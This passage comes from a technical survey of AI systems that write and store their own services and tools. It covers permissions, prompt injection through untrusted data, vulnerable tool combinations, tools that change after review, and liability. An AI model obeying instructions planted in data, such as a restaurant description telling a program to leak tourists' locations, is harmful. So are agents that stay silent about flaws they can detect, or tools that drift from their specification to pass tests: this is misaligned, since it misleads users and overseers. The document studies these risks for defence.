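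An agent that misuses its access does harm while it is working, so an operator has to limit what the agent can do. The operator also has to limit the generated service's own account, because the service can do harm months after the model has finished. It is often convenient to give both the same broad credentials, but a generator that has an administrator's password may write that password into a service's code.

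Somebody also has to decide which permissions the task requires. If the model that writes the service also requests its permissions, a mistake that leads it to write unneeded code can also lead it to request unneeded access. Deriving the permissions from the service's registry entry is safer. A service described as finding restaurants then gets only read access to restaurant data, whatever its code attempts. However, the permissions are only as precise as the description, and many descriptions are a single sentence.

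### Untrusted text in the prompt

A model that writes a service reads text from many people, and any of that text can contain an instruction in place of ordinary data. The guide's prompt contains a tourist's wishes, the registry of Kasnesis and colleagues supplies a captured message, and Healer supplies the values of variables, which may include whatever a user last typed into a form. A restaurant owner could write in the restaurant's description that every program reading this table must also send the tourist's location to a certain address. If that description reaches the prompt, the model may follow the instruction and write a service that leaks the location of everyone who uses it.

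Code from outside sources is particularly risky. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) hid malicious code in eight popular open-source projects, making 371 samples. They asked six models to turn each project into a reusable tool and counted how often each model refused. Qwen3-235B refused most often, at 7.28 percent of the time, while GPT-4o refused 0.27 percent of the time. When told to assess the project's safety first and refuse if it was unsafe, Qwen3-235B refused 69.0 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 2.7 to 68.5 percent. So these two models could recognise most of the malicious code but did not look for it unprompted, and even with the safety instruction they accepted nearly a third of the samples.

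No filter reliably separates instructions from data, since both are text. An operator can reduce the risk by giving the generator field names and types instead of free text, but this removes information the generator may need, such as the captured reply that shows which unit a crowd monitor uses. Blocking the finished service's internet access is a stronger defence. The restaurant finder might still contain code to send a tourist's location to an outside address, but it could not connect to that address.

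### When the same service is written twice

If a generated service is lost and rewritten, or each server writes its own copy, callers may find that two services with the same name behave differently. Two login services that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in Farinha's experiment show how small the difference can be. The specification listed an email address and a password, but a test also sent a name. The version written without security instructions ignored the extra field and logged the user in, while the version written with them rejected the request with status code 401, which normally means that the login details are wrong.

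Both services follow the specification, which doesn't mention extra fields. A caller that has always sent the name will work with one and fail with the other, and its developers will look for the fault in the passwords because the status code is 401. Here the prompts differed, but identical requests can also produce different code, as they did in SelfEvolve's evaluation.

The remedy is to generate the code once, store it and give every server the same copy. When a new version is needed, the system should treat it as a change to the service and compare it with the old one. A log of each prompt, the model's name and version, and the finished code lets an engineer find out which version of the code answered a given caller. The finished code is the most important part of the log, because the prompt may not produce it again and the provider may have withdrawn that version of the model. Logs do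 not prevent failures by themselves, and if the prompts contain program state or recorded requests, the logs also collect personal data and need protection.

### Stored services that age or spread a fault

Code that is kept fixed can become wrong when its surroundings change. A stored crowd monitor that assumes an area of 400 square metres will be wrong once the city enlarges the square. The monitor can also become unsafe if somebody uses it for a new purpose.

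Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks, each pair aimed at a different kind of vulnerability. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an archive into a folder, and it could write and store a tool to do this. It then had to unpack another archive, which might contain a file path leading out of the folder into the system's own files. A tool that follows every path in the archive does the first task correctly but could overwrite a system file in the second.

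Across eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second task was unsafe in 65.5 percent of cases on average. (The paper's introduction gives "over 76%", but that was the result for the worst model, GPT-4o.) In 34.5 percent of cases, the stored tool was vulnerable. In another 31 percent, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, for instance by leaving out a check between two steps. A scan before promotion could catch only the cases where the tool was vulnerable.

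The rates do not estimate how often an ordinary request goes wrong, because the researchers chose half of the tasks for their risk. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the eight models tested and had the lowest unsafe rate. In another example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, and the tool left in age and postal code, which can be enough to identify a patient.

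Shao and colleagues propose scanning each tool before storing it and having a model check it again whenever the agent uses it for something new. They did not test either step. The second check would address the problem with the medical records if the model knows which details identify a patient. But it adds a model call to each new kind of use, so stored code loses some of its speed advantage. An operator can instead give each stored service an expiry date and rerun its tests whenever a table or service it depends on changes.

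A stored fault can also spread to new code, because models imitate what they find. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, asked agents using GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to add a back end to a project. The project was either empty or already contained up to five finished back ends, which the new one did not need. The existing back ends were either secure or had flaws of a kind that the new one could also have. Compared with an empty project, the share of new back ends that worked and were secure fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the existing ones were insecure, and rose by 4.4 points when they were secure.

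The effect was much larger when the agent had to study the surrounding code. In a second experiment, agents filled a gap in one of five real C and C++ projects, where similar code elsewhere in the project was either secure or insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known flaw in 91 percent of runs with secure examples and 42 percent with insecure ones. The average difference across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 percentage points. A registry of generated services may create the same conditions, because the model that writes the next service often reads the earlier ones, and any flaw it copies adds another insecure example to the registry.

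A warning against copying bugs narrowed the gap in the C and C++ projects for every model but did not close it. An instruction to follow the existing style widened it for every model, which is a problem because operators want new services to fit the existing system. When the researchers asked three of the agents whether their flawed code contained any bugs, the agents found the flaw 69.9 percent of the time on average. They rarely mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

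A second call that asks the model to look for bugs is therefore a worthwhile check, and it takes seconds. Its value in practice depends on how often it raises false alarms, which the experiment did not measure. Sun and colleagues asked only about code that contained the flaw, so the agents may raise just as many alarms about sound code. If so, a system that rejects every flagged service might reject nearly everything.

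### How good is human review?

People miss flaws too. The flaws in the C and C++ experiment were all real ones that programmers had once let through, in widely used projects whose code anyone can read. Security experts wrote BaxBench's tests and specifications by hand, but von Arx and colleagues found two wrong tests and two ambiguous specifications among the 28 tasks. Their own human reviewers often disagreed about whether a set of attacks was thorough enough. The automated attacks found more weaknesses of known types than the experts' attacks did.

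Human review is also slow. Von Arx and colleagues allow 15 minutes to verify one generated benchmark task. At that pace, reviewing 40 new services a day would take ten hours, and a caller requesting a crowd density would not wait 15 minutes for the result. Reviewers under pressure to keep up may start approving code without reading it. That would be worse than openly having no review, because others would rely on the approval.

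These are good arguments against having a person read every line, but weaker arguments against any human review, because the automated attacks only look for kinds of weakness that somebody has thought of. Both the plain version and the version with Farinha's requirements failed when attacked with a malicious search pattern that takes the computer a very long time to process. None of the 41 requirements for that program covered this problem. An experienced reviewer might have noticed it.

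People can also set limits that apply to many services at once. For example, a person can decide that generated services may read sensor data but never charge a card. That limit also applies to services that have not been written yet. It doesn't catch wrong results from services that stay within it, so this approach works best where a wrong result does little harm.

### Who is liable

A reviewer's approval helps to establish who is responsible for the code. If nobody reviews it, the company that sells the system can't blame the model, which has no legal responsibility. The European Union's new product liability law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, counts software as a product. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after its sale. According to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer who designs a product with the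 ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

Suppose a home system writes its own heating program a year after its sale, and the program overheats a boiler and injures someone. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates. Courts will have to decide whether that control covers a program the product wrote by itself at a user's request. The sentence about unexpected behaviour suggests it often will.

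The law compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for property or data used only for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so if a generated service charges a customer twice, the customer has to rely on other laws. The law also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The directive also gives companies a reason to keep the logs of prompts and code. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once an injured person has made a plausible claim. If the manufacturer does not, the court must presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption, but it would have little evidence to use if it had not stored the heating program.

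Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that go on sale after that date. A home system sold earlier remains under the previous directive, from 1985, which does not mention software.

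## How generated services differ from a fixed catalogue of tools

A manufacturer can avoid releasing unreviewed code by limiting the system to a fixed catalogue of tools that people have checked in advance, instead of letting it write code. (Researchers usually call a service a *tool* when its caller is a language model.) With a fixed catalogue, the Hyderabad guide would have its nine services and could not add a tenth.

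| | Fixed catalogue | Service generated on request |
|---|---|---|
| What can people test before release? | Every tool, but not every combination | The generator and its checks, but not the service |
| Who approved the code? | The people who chose the tools | Nobody, unless the caller waits for a reviewer |
| Does the same request meet the same code twice? | Yes, until somebody updates the tool | Only if the system stores the first version |
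| How does the code get access? | People grant it tool by tool | The service works within limits set for all generated code |
| What happens when nothing fits? | The system refuses, or uses a tool that nearly fits | The system writes a service, if it notices the gap |
| What are the cost and delay? | Engineers' time before release | Model fees, and seconds to minutes for the first caller |

Some systems combine a fixed catalogue with generated tools. INSTRMCP, which lets a model run table-top science experiments, accepts new tools while it is running because no fixed set could cover every experiment. According to *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026), new tools go through the same code scan and consent requests as the built-in ones. They also get direct access to live instruments, so a fault that the scan misses can affect real equipment.

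*El Agente Forjador* reports a test of five models on 24 tasks in quantum chemistry and quantum dynamics. The models either wrote tools for each task or used a set that Claude Opus 4.6 had built earlier. With the ready-made set, the average chemistry score rose from 81.5 to 85.8 percent and model fees fell by about half. On the dynamics tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 needed 15 minutes on average instead of 128. However, Claude had built the set while working through the same 24 tasks, so the tools suited them unusually well, whereas a real catalogue has to serve requests that nobody had seen when it was built.

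### The argument for a catalogue

The argument has three premises:

1. The set of tools is finite, so people can check all of it.
2. Somebody has checked each tool.
3. No tool changes between the check and its use.

If all three are true, the system runs only code that somebody has checked. The answer can still be wrong if the system combines the tools incorrectly or gives them the wrong inputs.

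People can test every tool in a fixed catalogue, but not every combination of tools. Nine tools can form 81 chains of two calls, 729 chains of three and 59,049 chains of five, if a tool can appear more than once. A chain can be any length, so the number of possible chains is unlimited.

Two harmless tools can also be dangerous together. Suppose one tool reads customers' email addresses and another posts text on a public website. Both work as intended, but a model that uses the first and then the second can publish the addresses. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) looked for such pairs among *skills*, packs of instructions and sometimes scripts that a model loads for a particular kind of task. A program compared all 211,575 pairs of 651 individually safe skills with ten forbidden patterns and flagged 22 percent of the pairs. Two models and a human reviewer then examined a sample of the flagged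 pairs and found that only about 18 percent were real risks. At that rate, thousands of the pairs would still be dangerous. The same 651 skills would form almost 46 million groups of three.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites a study of 20 applications with 998 tools in total. Of the 365 vulnerabilities confirmed, 302 appeared only when several tools ran together. An operator can block some combinations, for instance by forbidding the system from posting publicly after it has read customer data, but somebody has to think of each rule.

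Even if the second premise is true, the result can be wrong, because a model can choose the wrong tool or call the right one incorrectly. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), Claude loaded all the skills that people had selected for a task in only 49 percent of runs, and adding irrelevant skills lowered this to 31 percent.

*MCPGen* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in calling tools. It gave 11 models the first half of a working process, with descriptions of tested tools, and asked for the second half and a program to run the whole process. The models failed in 828 of 1,100 attempts, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded 57 percent of the time. The most common error was calling a tool with arguments that broke its declared format, which accounted for about a third of the failures with a usable error record. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and had one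 attempt at each task, without seeing any errors, so a current model that can test its program would probably do much better.

Errors of this kind are visible because the system rejects the call before the tool runs. But if the guide asks a working crowd monitor about the wrong square, the call has the right format, so the system accepts it and the tourist gets accurate information about the wrong place.

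### Tools that change after the check

An operator can easily satisfy the third premise by keeping a copy of each tool's code and running only that copy. But many tools run on other companies' servers, which models reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for describing and calling tools. The owner of such a server can replace the code at any time.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found tools whose behaviour differed between versions although their descriptions were the same. One version of DBHub, which gives models access to databases, allowed a call to change data even in read-only mode. A later version refused the same call. If the server's owner went back to the old version, the fault would return without any change in the description.

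Waiting for approval can also be risky, because the call may run on a different version of the tool from the one in use when it was approved. GitHub's tool for creating a repository, a place to store a project's code, has an optional "private" setting. If a call omits it, version 1.4 creates a private repository and version 1.3 creates a public one. A call that a person approves under version 1.4 will therefore make the code public if it omits the setting and reaches a server running version 1.3. The tool's descriptions differ between versions in this case, but the call doesn't record which one the model had read. Kim and Kang found that stating the setting explicitly kept the repository private in both versions.

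Such changes are common enough to affect a catalogue within months. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to tools on 16 servers for 77 days and found seven tools that behaved differently, although every server still reported the same version number. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the first and latest versions of a large set of tools and found that developers had modified 32.5 percent of the originals and withdrawn another 22.1 percent. The share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 percent in 12 weeks. A public registry may not reveal any of this. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), the MCP registry keeps versions of a server's description and address but not of its tool definitions.

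### The same faults in generated services

Generated services share these weaknesses, so the weaknesses are not a reason to generate services instead. A generated service also works in combination with others, a model can call it wrongly, and it may depend on a remote service that changes. Nobody has checked its code, either, and a second copy may behave differently from the first.

Yang and colleagues also had models write the tools for each project. Of the tools written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 63.8 percent passed their own tests, but only 41 percent of projects passed when all their tools were generated. A project has about nine tools and one faulty tool can make it fail, so the lower pass rate for projects does not establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that tools which work alone often fail together. If faults occurred independently, fewer than 2 percent of projects would have nine sound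 tools. Because 41 percent passed, the faults must cluster in certain projects, or the project tests must miss many of them.

A library of generated tools can be almost entirely wrong without anyone noticing. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 build tools during a series of tasks and then tested 222 of them on new inputs. Of these, 215 scored zero, while hand-written versions passed every test. The generated tools had run without errors, and the checks during the series covered only the answers to the tasks. The tools did not clearly help with the tasks. Claude completed 34 percent of the tasks without making tools, and between 29 and 36 percent with the three methods that involved making them. Because so many scores were exactly zero, they may have a common cause, such as output in a format the tests did not accept, and the share of wrong tools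 might be lower under other tests.

Better checking can improve what models write for themselves. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills that models had written lowered their success by 8 to 12 percentage points compared with no skills, while skills curated by people raised it by 18 to 25. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), self-written skills helped, but less than human-written ones. In October 2026, *Skill∞* tested GPT-6 Luna on the *SkillsBench* tasks. The model succeeded 45.5 percent of the time without skills, 42.9 percent with skills it had written once, and 56.4 percent with human-curated ones. With skills that an automatic process had repeatedly improved, it reached 60.7 percent. Skills consist mainly of instructions, so these percentages do not apply directly to services.

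When a catalogue contains a suitable tool, there is little reason to generate another. The choice is harder when it doesn't, because the caller would otherwise get nothing. How good a generated service has to be depends on what the caller loses by not having it.

### Tool-Genesis: designing the interface as well as the code

*Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether models can design reusable tools from an abstract description. The benchmark contains 86 MCP servers with 508 tools, for example for searching Airbnb listings. A model gets a description of what a server is for, but not of which tools it has. It has to decide on the tools, their names and their parameters, and then write the code. The models did this either in one pass or as agents that could run and correct their code over up to ten steps.

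Xia and colleagues measured four things:

1. Whether the server produces a valid list of tools and starts.
2. How closely the tools' names and parameters match the original ones.
3. How closely their replies match the expected ones in 9,441 unit tests, some of which cover errors and boundary cases.
4. How well another model, Qwen3-14B, can carry out tasks with the generated tools, compared with the originals.

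| | GPT-5.1, one pass | GPT-5.1, agent | Gemini 3 Flash, one pass | Gemini 3 Flash, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server starts | 76% | 94% | 14% | 98% |
| Interface match | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Replies, ordinary tests | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Replies, with boundary cases | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Usefulness for tasks | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

Running the code helped both models, especially Gemini, whose servers seldom started otherwise. It did much less for the replies. (The paper's text puts Gemini's score with boundary cases at 0.726, but its results table has 0.255.)

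The last three rows don't show the share of tools that were correct. In each unit test, half of the score measures whether the reply has the expected fields, and half measures how similar its whole text is to the expected reply. A crowd monitor that returned a density of 0.3 when the correct value was 2.4 would get full marks for the fields and probably nearly full marks for the text. A correct monitor would lose points if it called the field "crowding" instead of "density".

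The score for usefulness is not the share of tasks completed either, although Xia and colleagues call it a success rate. For each task, a model grades Qwen's work from 0 to 1, once with the original tools and once with the generated ones. The score is then

(1 − grade with original tools) / (1 − grade with generated tools).

If Qwen gets 0.8 with the original tools and 0.5 with the generated ones, the score is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing methods than for estimating how often a generated tool would be right. The large gain from running the code is useful because a system can run code even when it has no tests.

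### Amazon's tools for warehouse alarms

A company with a written procedure and records of past cases can give the model far more information. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) describes such a system at Amazon. It handles alarms at a warehouse loading dock by following a procedure with 44 checks and 19 possible actions. A check might be whether a robot's error rate is above a limit, and the actions range from redirecting packages to shutting down equipment.

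At first, a model wrote new code for every check on every alarm, usually over 10 to 20 turns. Since the same checks recur, Kujanpää and colleagues had a model write one permanent tool for each check in advance:

1. A model carries out the check on three past cases. The system records its code, the databases' replies and whether the result was right.
2. A second model, GLM-4.7, writes a tool from this record and the text of the procedure.
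3. The system runs the tool on 100 to 200 past cases with known answers.
4. If some answers are wrong, GLM-4.7 diagnoses the failures and rewrites the tool, up to three times. The system keeps the version that passed the most cases.

When an alarm comes in, the system calls these tools. It generates code at run time only if a tool is missing or raises an error, and only for the check that needed that tool.

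Both the record and the repairs improved the tools. Given only the procedure, GLM-4.7 wrote a tool that was right on every held-out case 75.7 percent of the time. Adding the record raised this to 84.9 percent, adding repairs instead raised it to 89.3 percent, and adding both raised it to 94.5 percent. Of the 44 tools that Amazon put into use, 42 were right on every held-out case. Amazon included the other two because tools that failed usually did so on only one to three unusual cases out of about 200.

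The next table compares the system with and without the tools. Amazon does not publish the actual times, so the table shows them relative to the time for newly written code, which is set to 100. Kujanpää and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,500 past alarms.

| | New code for every check | Stored tools |
|---|---|---|
| Median time, Qwen3 32B | 100 | 58 |
| Time that 99% of alarms stay within, Qwen3 32B | 100 | 59 |
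| Alarms handled correctly, Qwen3 32B | 97.2% | 98.2% |
| Alarms handled correctly, GLM-4.5-Air | 98.3% | 99.2% |

The tools also return such short answers that the main model could call them directly, without a second model in between. In a controlled test, this cut the median time by a further 62 percent. Kujanpää and colleagues report up to 53 percent fewer errors. That figure is for GLM-4.5-Air and amounts to about 14 fewer errors in 1,500 alarms. Writing all 44 tools took about 800,000 tokens, and each alarm then needed about 8,800 fewer. If a token counts the same for every model, the tools had saved as many tokens as they took to write after roughly 90 alarms, and they have since been used on more than 5,000.

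These results rest on unusually good tests. Experts had specified the logic of every check, and the researchers had turned it into a program that supplied the known answers. That program already solved every check, though only on archived data. A city guide that receives a new request has no such program. But the method may not need so many known answers. In further experiments, five known cases per check were enough to make 91.8 percent of tools fully right, and a version in which models voted on the answers reached 91.6 percent.

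Even good tests can make a tool depart from its specification. One check required an average over five minutes. The first version of the tool calculated this correctly except for how it treated the start of the interval, and it failed six cases. A later version failed fewer cases by averaging over ten minutes, which contradicted the procedure. After Kujanpää and colleagues clarified the procedure and added cases, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a fully correct tool 99.9 percent of the time.

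### Promotion and what it must record

In Amazon's system, a model writes the code, but it must pass tests and human review before the system treats it as a catalogue entry. Models have kept their own tools for reuse since at least 2023. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy cite two early examples: Voyager, which learned reusable pieces of code while playing Minecraft, and CREATOR, which separated making a tool from using it.

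Systems differ widely in the checks a tool must pass before promotion. SelfEvolve relies on tests it writes itself. *OpenSage* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for building agents, checks a new tool's metadata, such as its description, interface and dependencies, and registers the tool immediately. It runs each set of tools in its own container, which keeps tools from interfering with one another but does not ensure that their answers are correct. Li and colleagues observed that the models of early 2026 used the feature inconsistently and sometimes misused it.

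*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a stricter proposal, in which a generated function has to pass tests that belong to its caller. The tests then cover what the caller needs, and the model that wrote the function cannot weaken them. The survey also cites Ponduru's recommendation that a new version replay recorded requests, run in a sandbox, serve a few users, and pass an independent review, in that order, before a wider release. The operator decides beforehand what would trigger a return to the old version.

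None of this helps the caller who is already waiting. The system can refuse that request or answer it with an unpromoted service that has very limited access. It can then start the longer checks if the same need comes up again.

Promotion also needs a record, because people will later have to decide whether the service is still fit for use. For the crowd monitor, it might look like this:

| What to record | Entry for the crowd monitor | What it is for |
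|---|---|---|
| Code and version | Version 3, with its exact packages | Restoring or comparing versions |
| Origin | The request, the prompt and the model | Finding other services with the same mistake |
| Contract | People per square metre; an error if there is no reading | Telling callers what they can rely on |
| Tests | 200 past readings, chosen by the guide's developers | Judging how independent the tests were |
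| Approval | A name and a date | Knowing whom to ask |
| Purpose and access | Advice for tourists; may only read crowd data | Preventing use in, say, an evacuation |
| Outside services | The sensor feed, with sample replies | Noticing when the feed changes |
| Use | Every request and reply, with the version | Finding faults that the tests missed |

*Diviner* (2026), a system that looks for the causes of faults in large computer networks, already keeps much of this information. Its registry records each tool's owner, version, scope and origin, and has a switch to turn each tool off. The system also counts each tool's successes and failures.

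The last two rows of the table cover faults that tests before promotion cannot find. At Amazon, one data source switched from percentages to decimals without notice, so that 75 became 0.75. A tool that raises an alarm above 60 percent would never raise one again, and because it would not produce an error, the system would not fall back on new code. A monitoring model that reviews the logs detected the change. It also found a tool that had passed its tests but returned yes too often in use, because the live data counted all past events while the procedure referred only to current ones. Such faults are easier to find with stored tools than with code that changes on every request, because a stored tool gives the same answer to the same input.

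When the monitoring model flags a tool, the system generates and tests a new version, and a person reviews it before promotion. Kujanpää and colleagues keep the human review because they can't guarantee that the automatic checks would catch every failure. Operators can return to an earlier version by changing a setting, but they haven't had to yet. The researchers have used the method for only one application.
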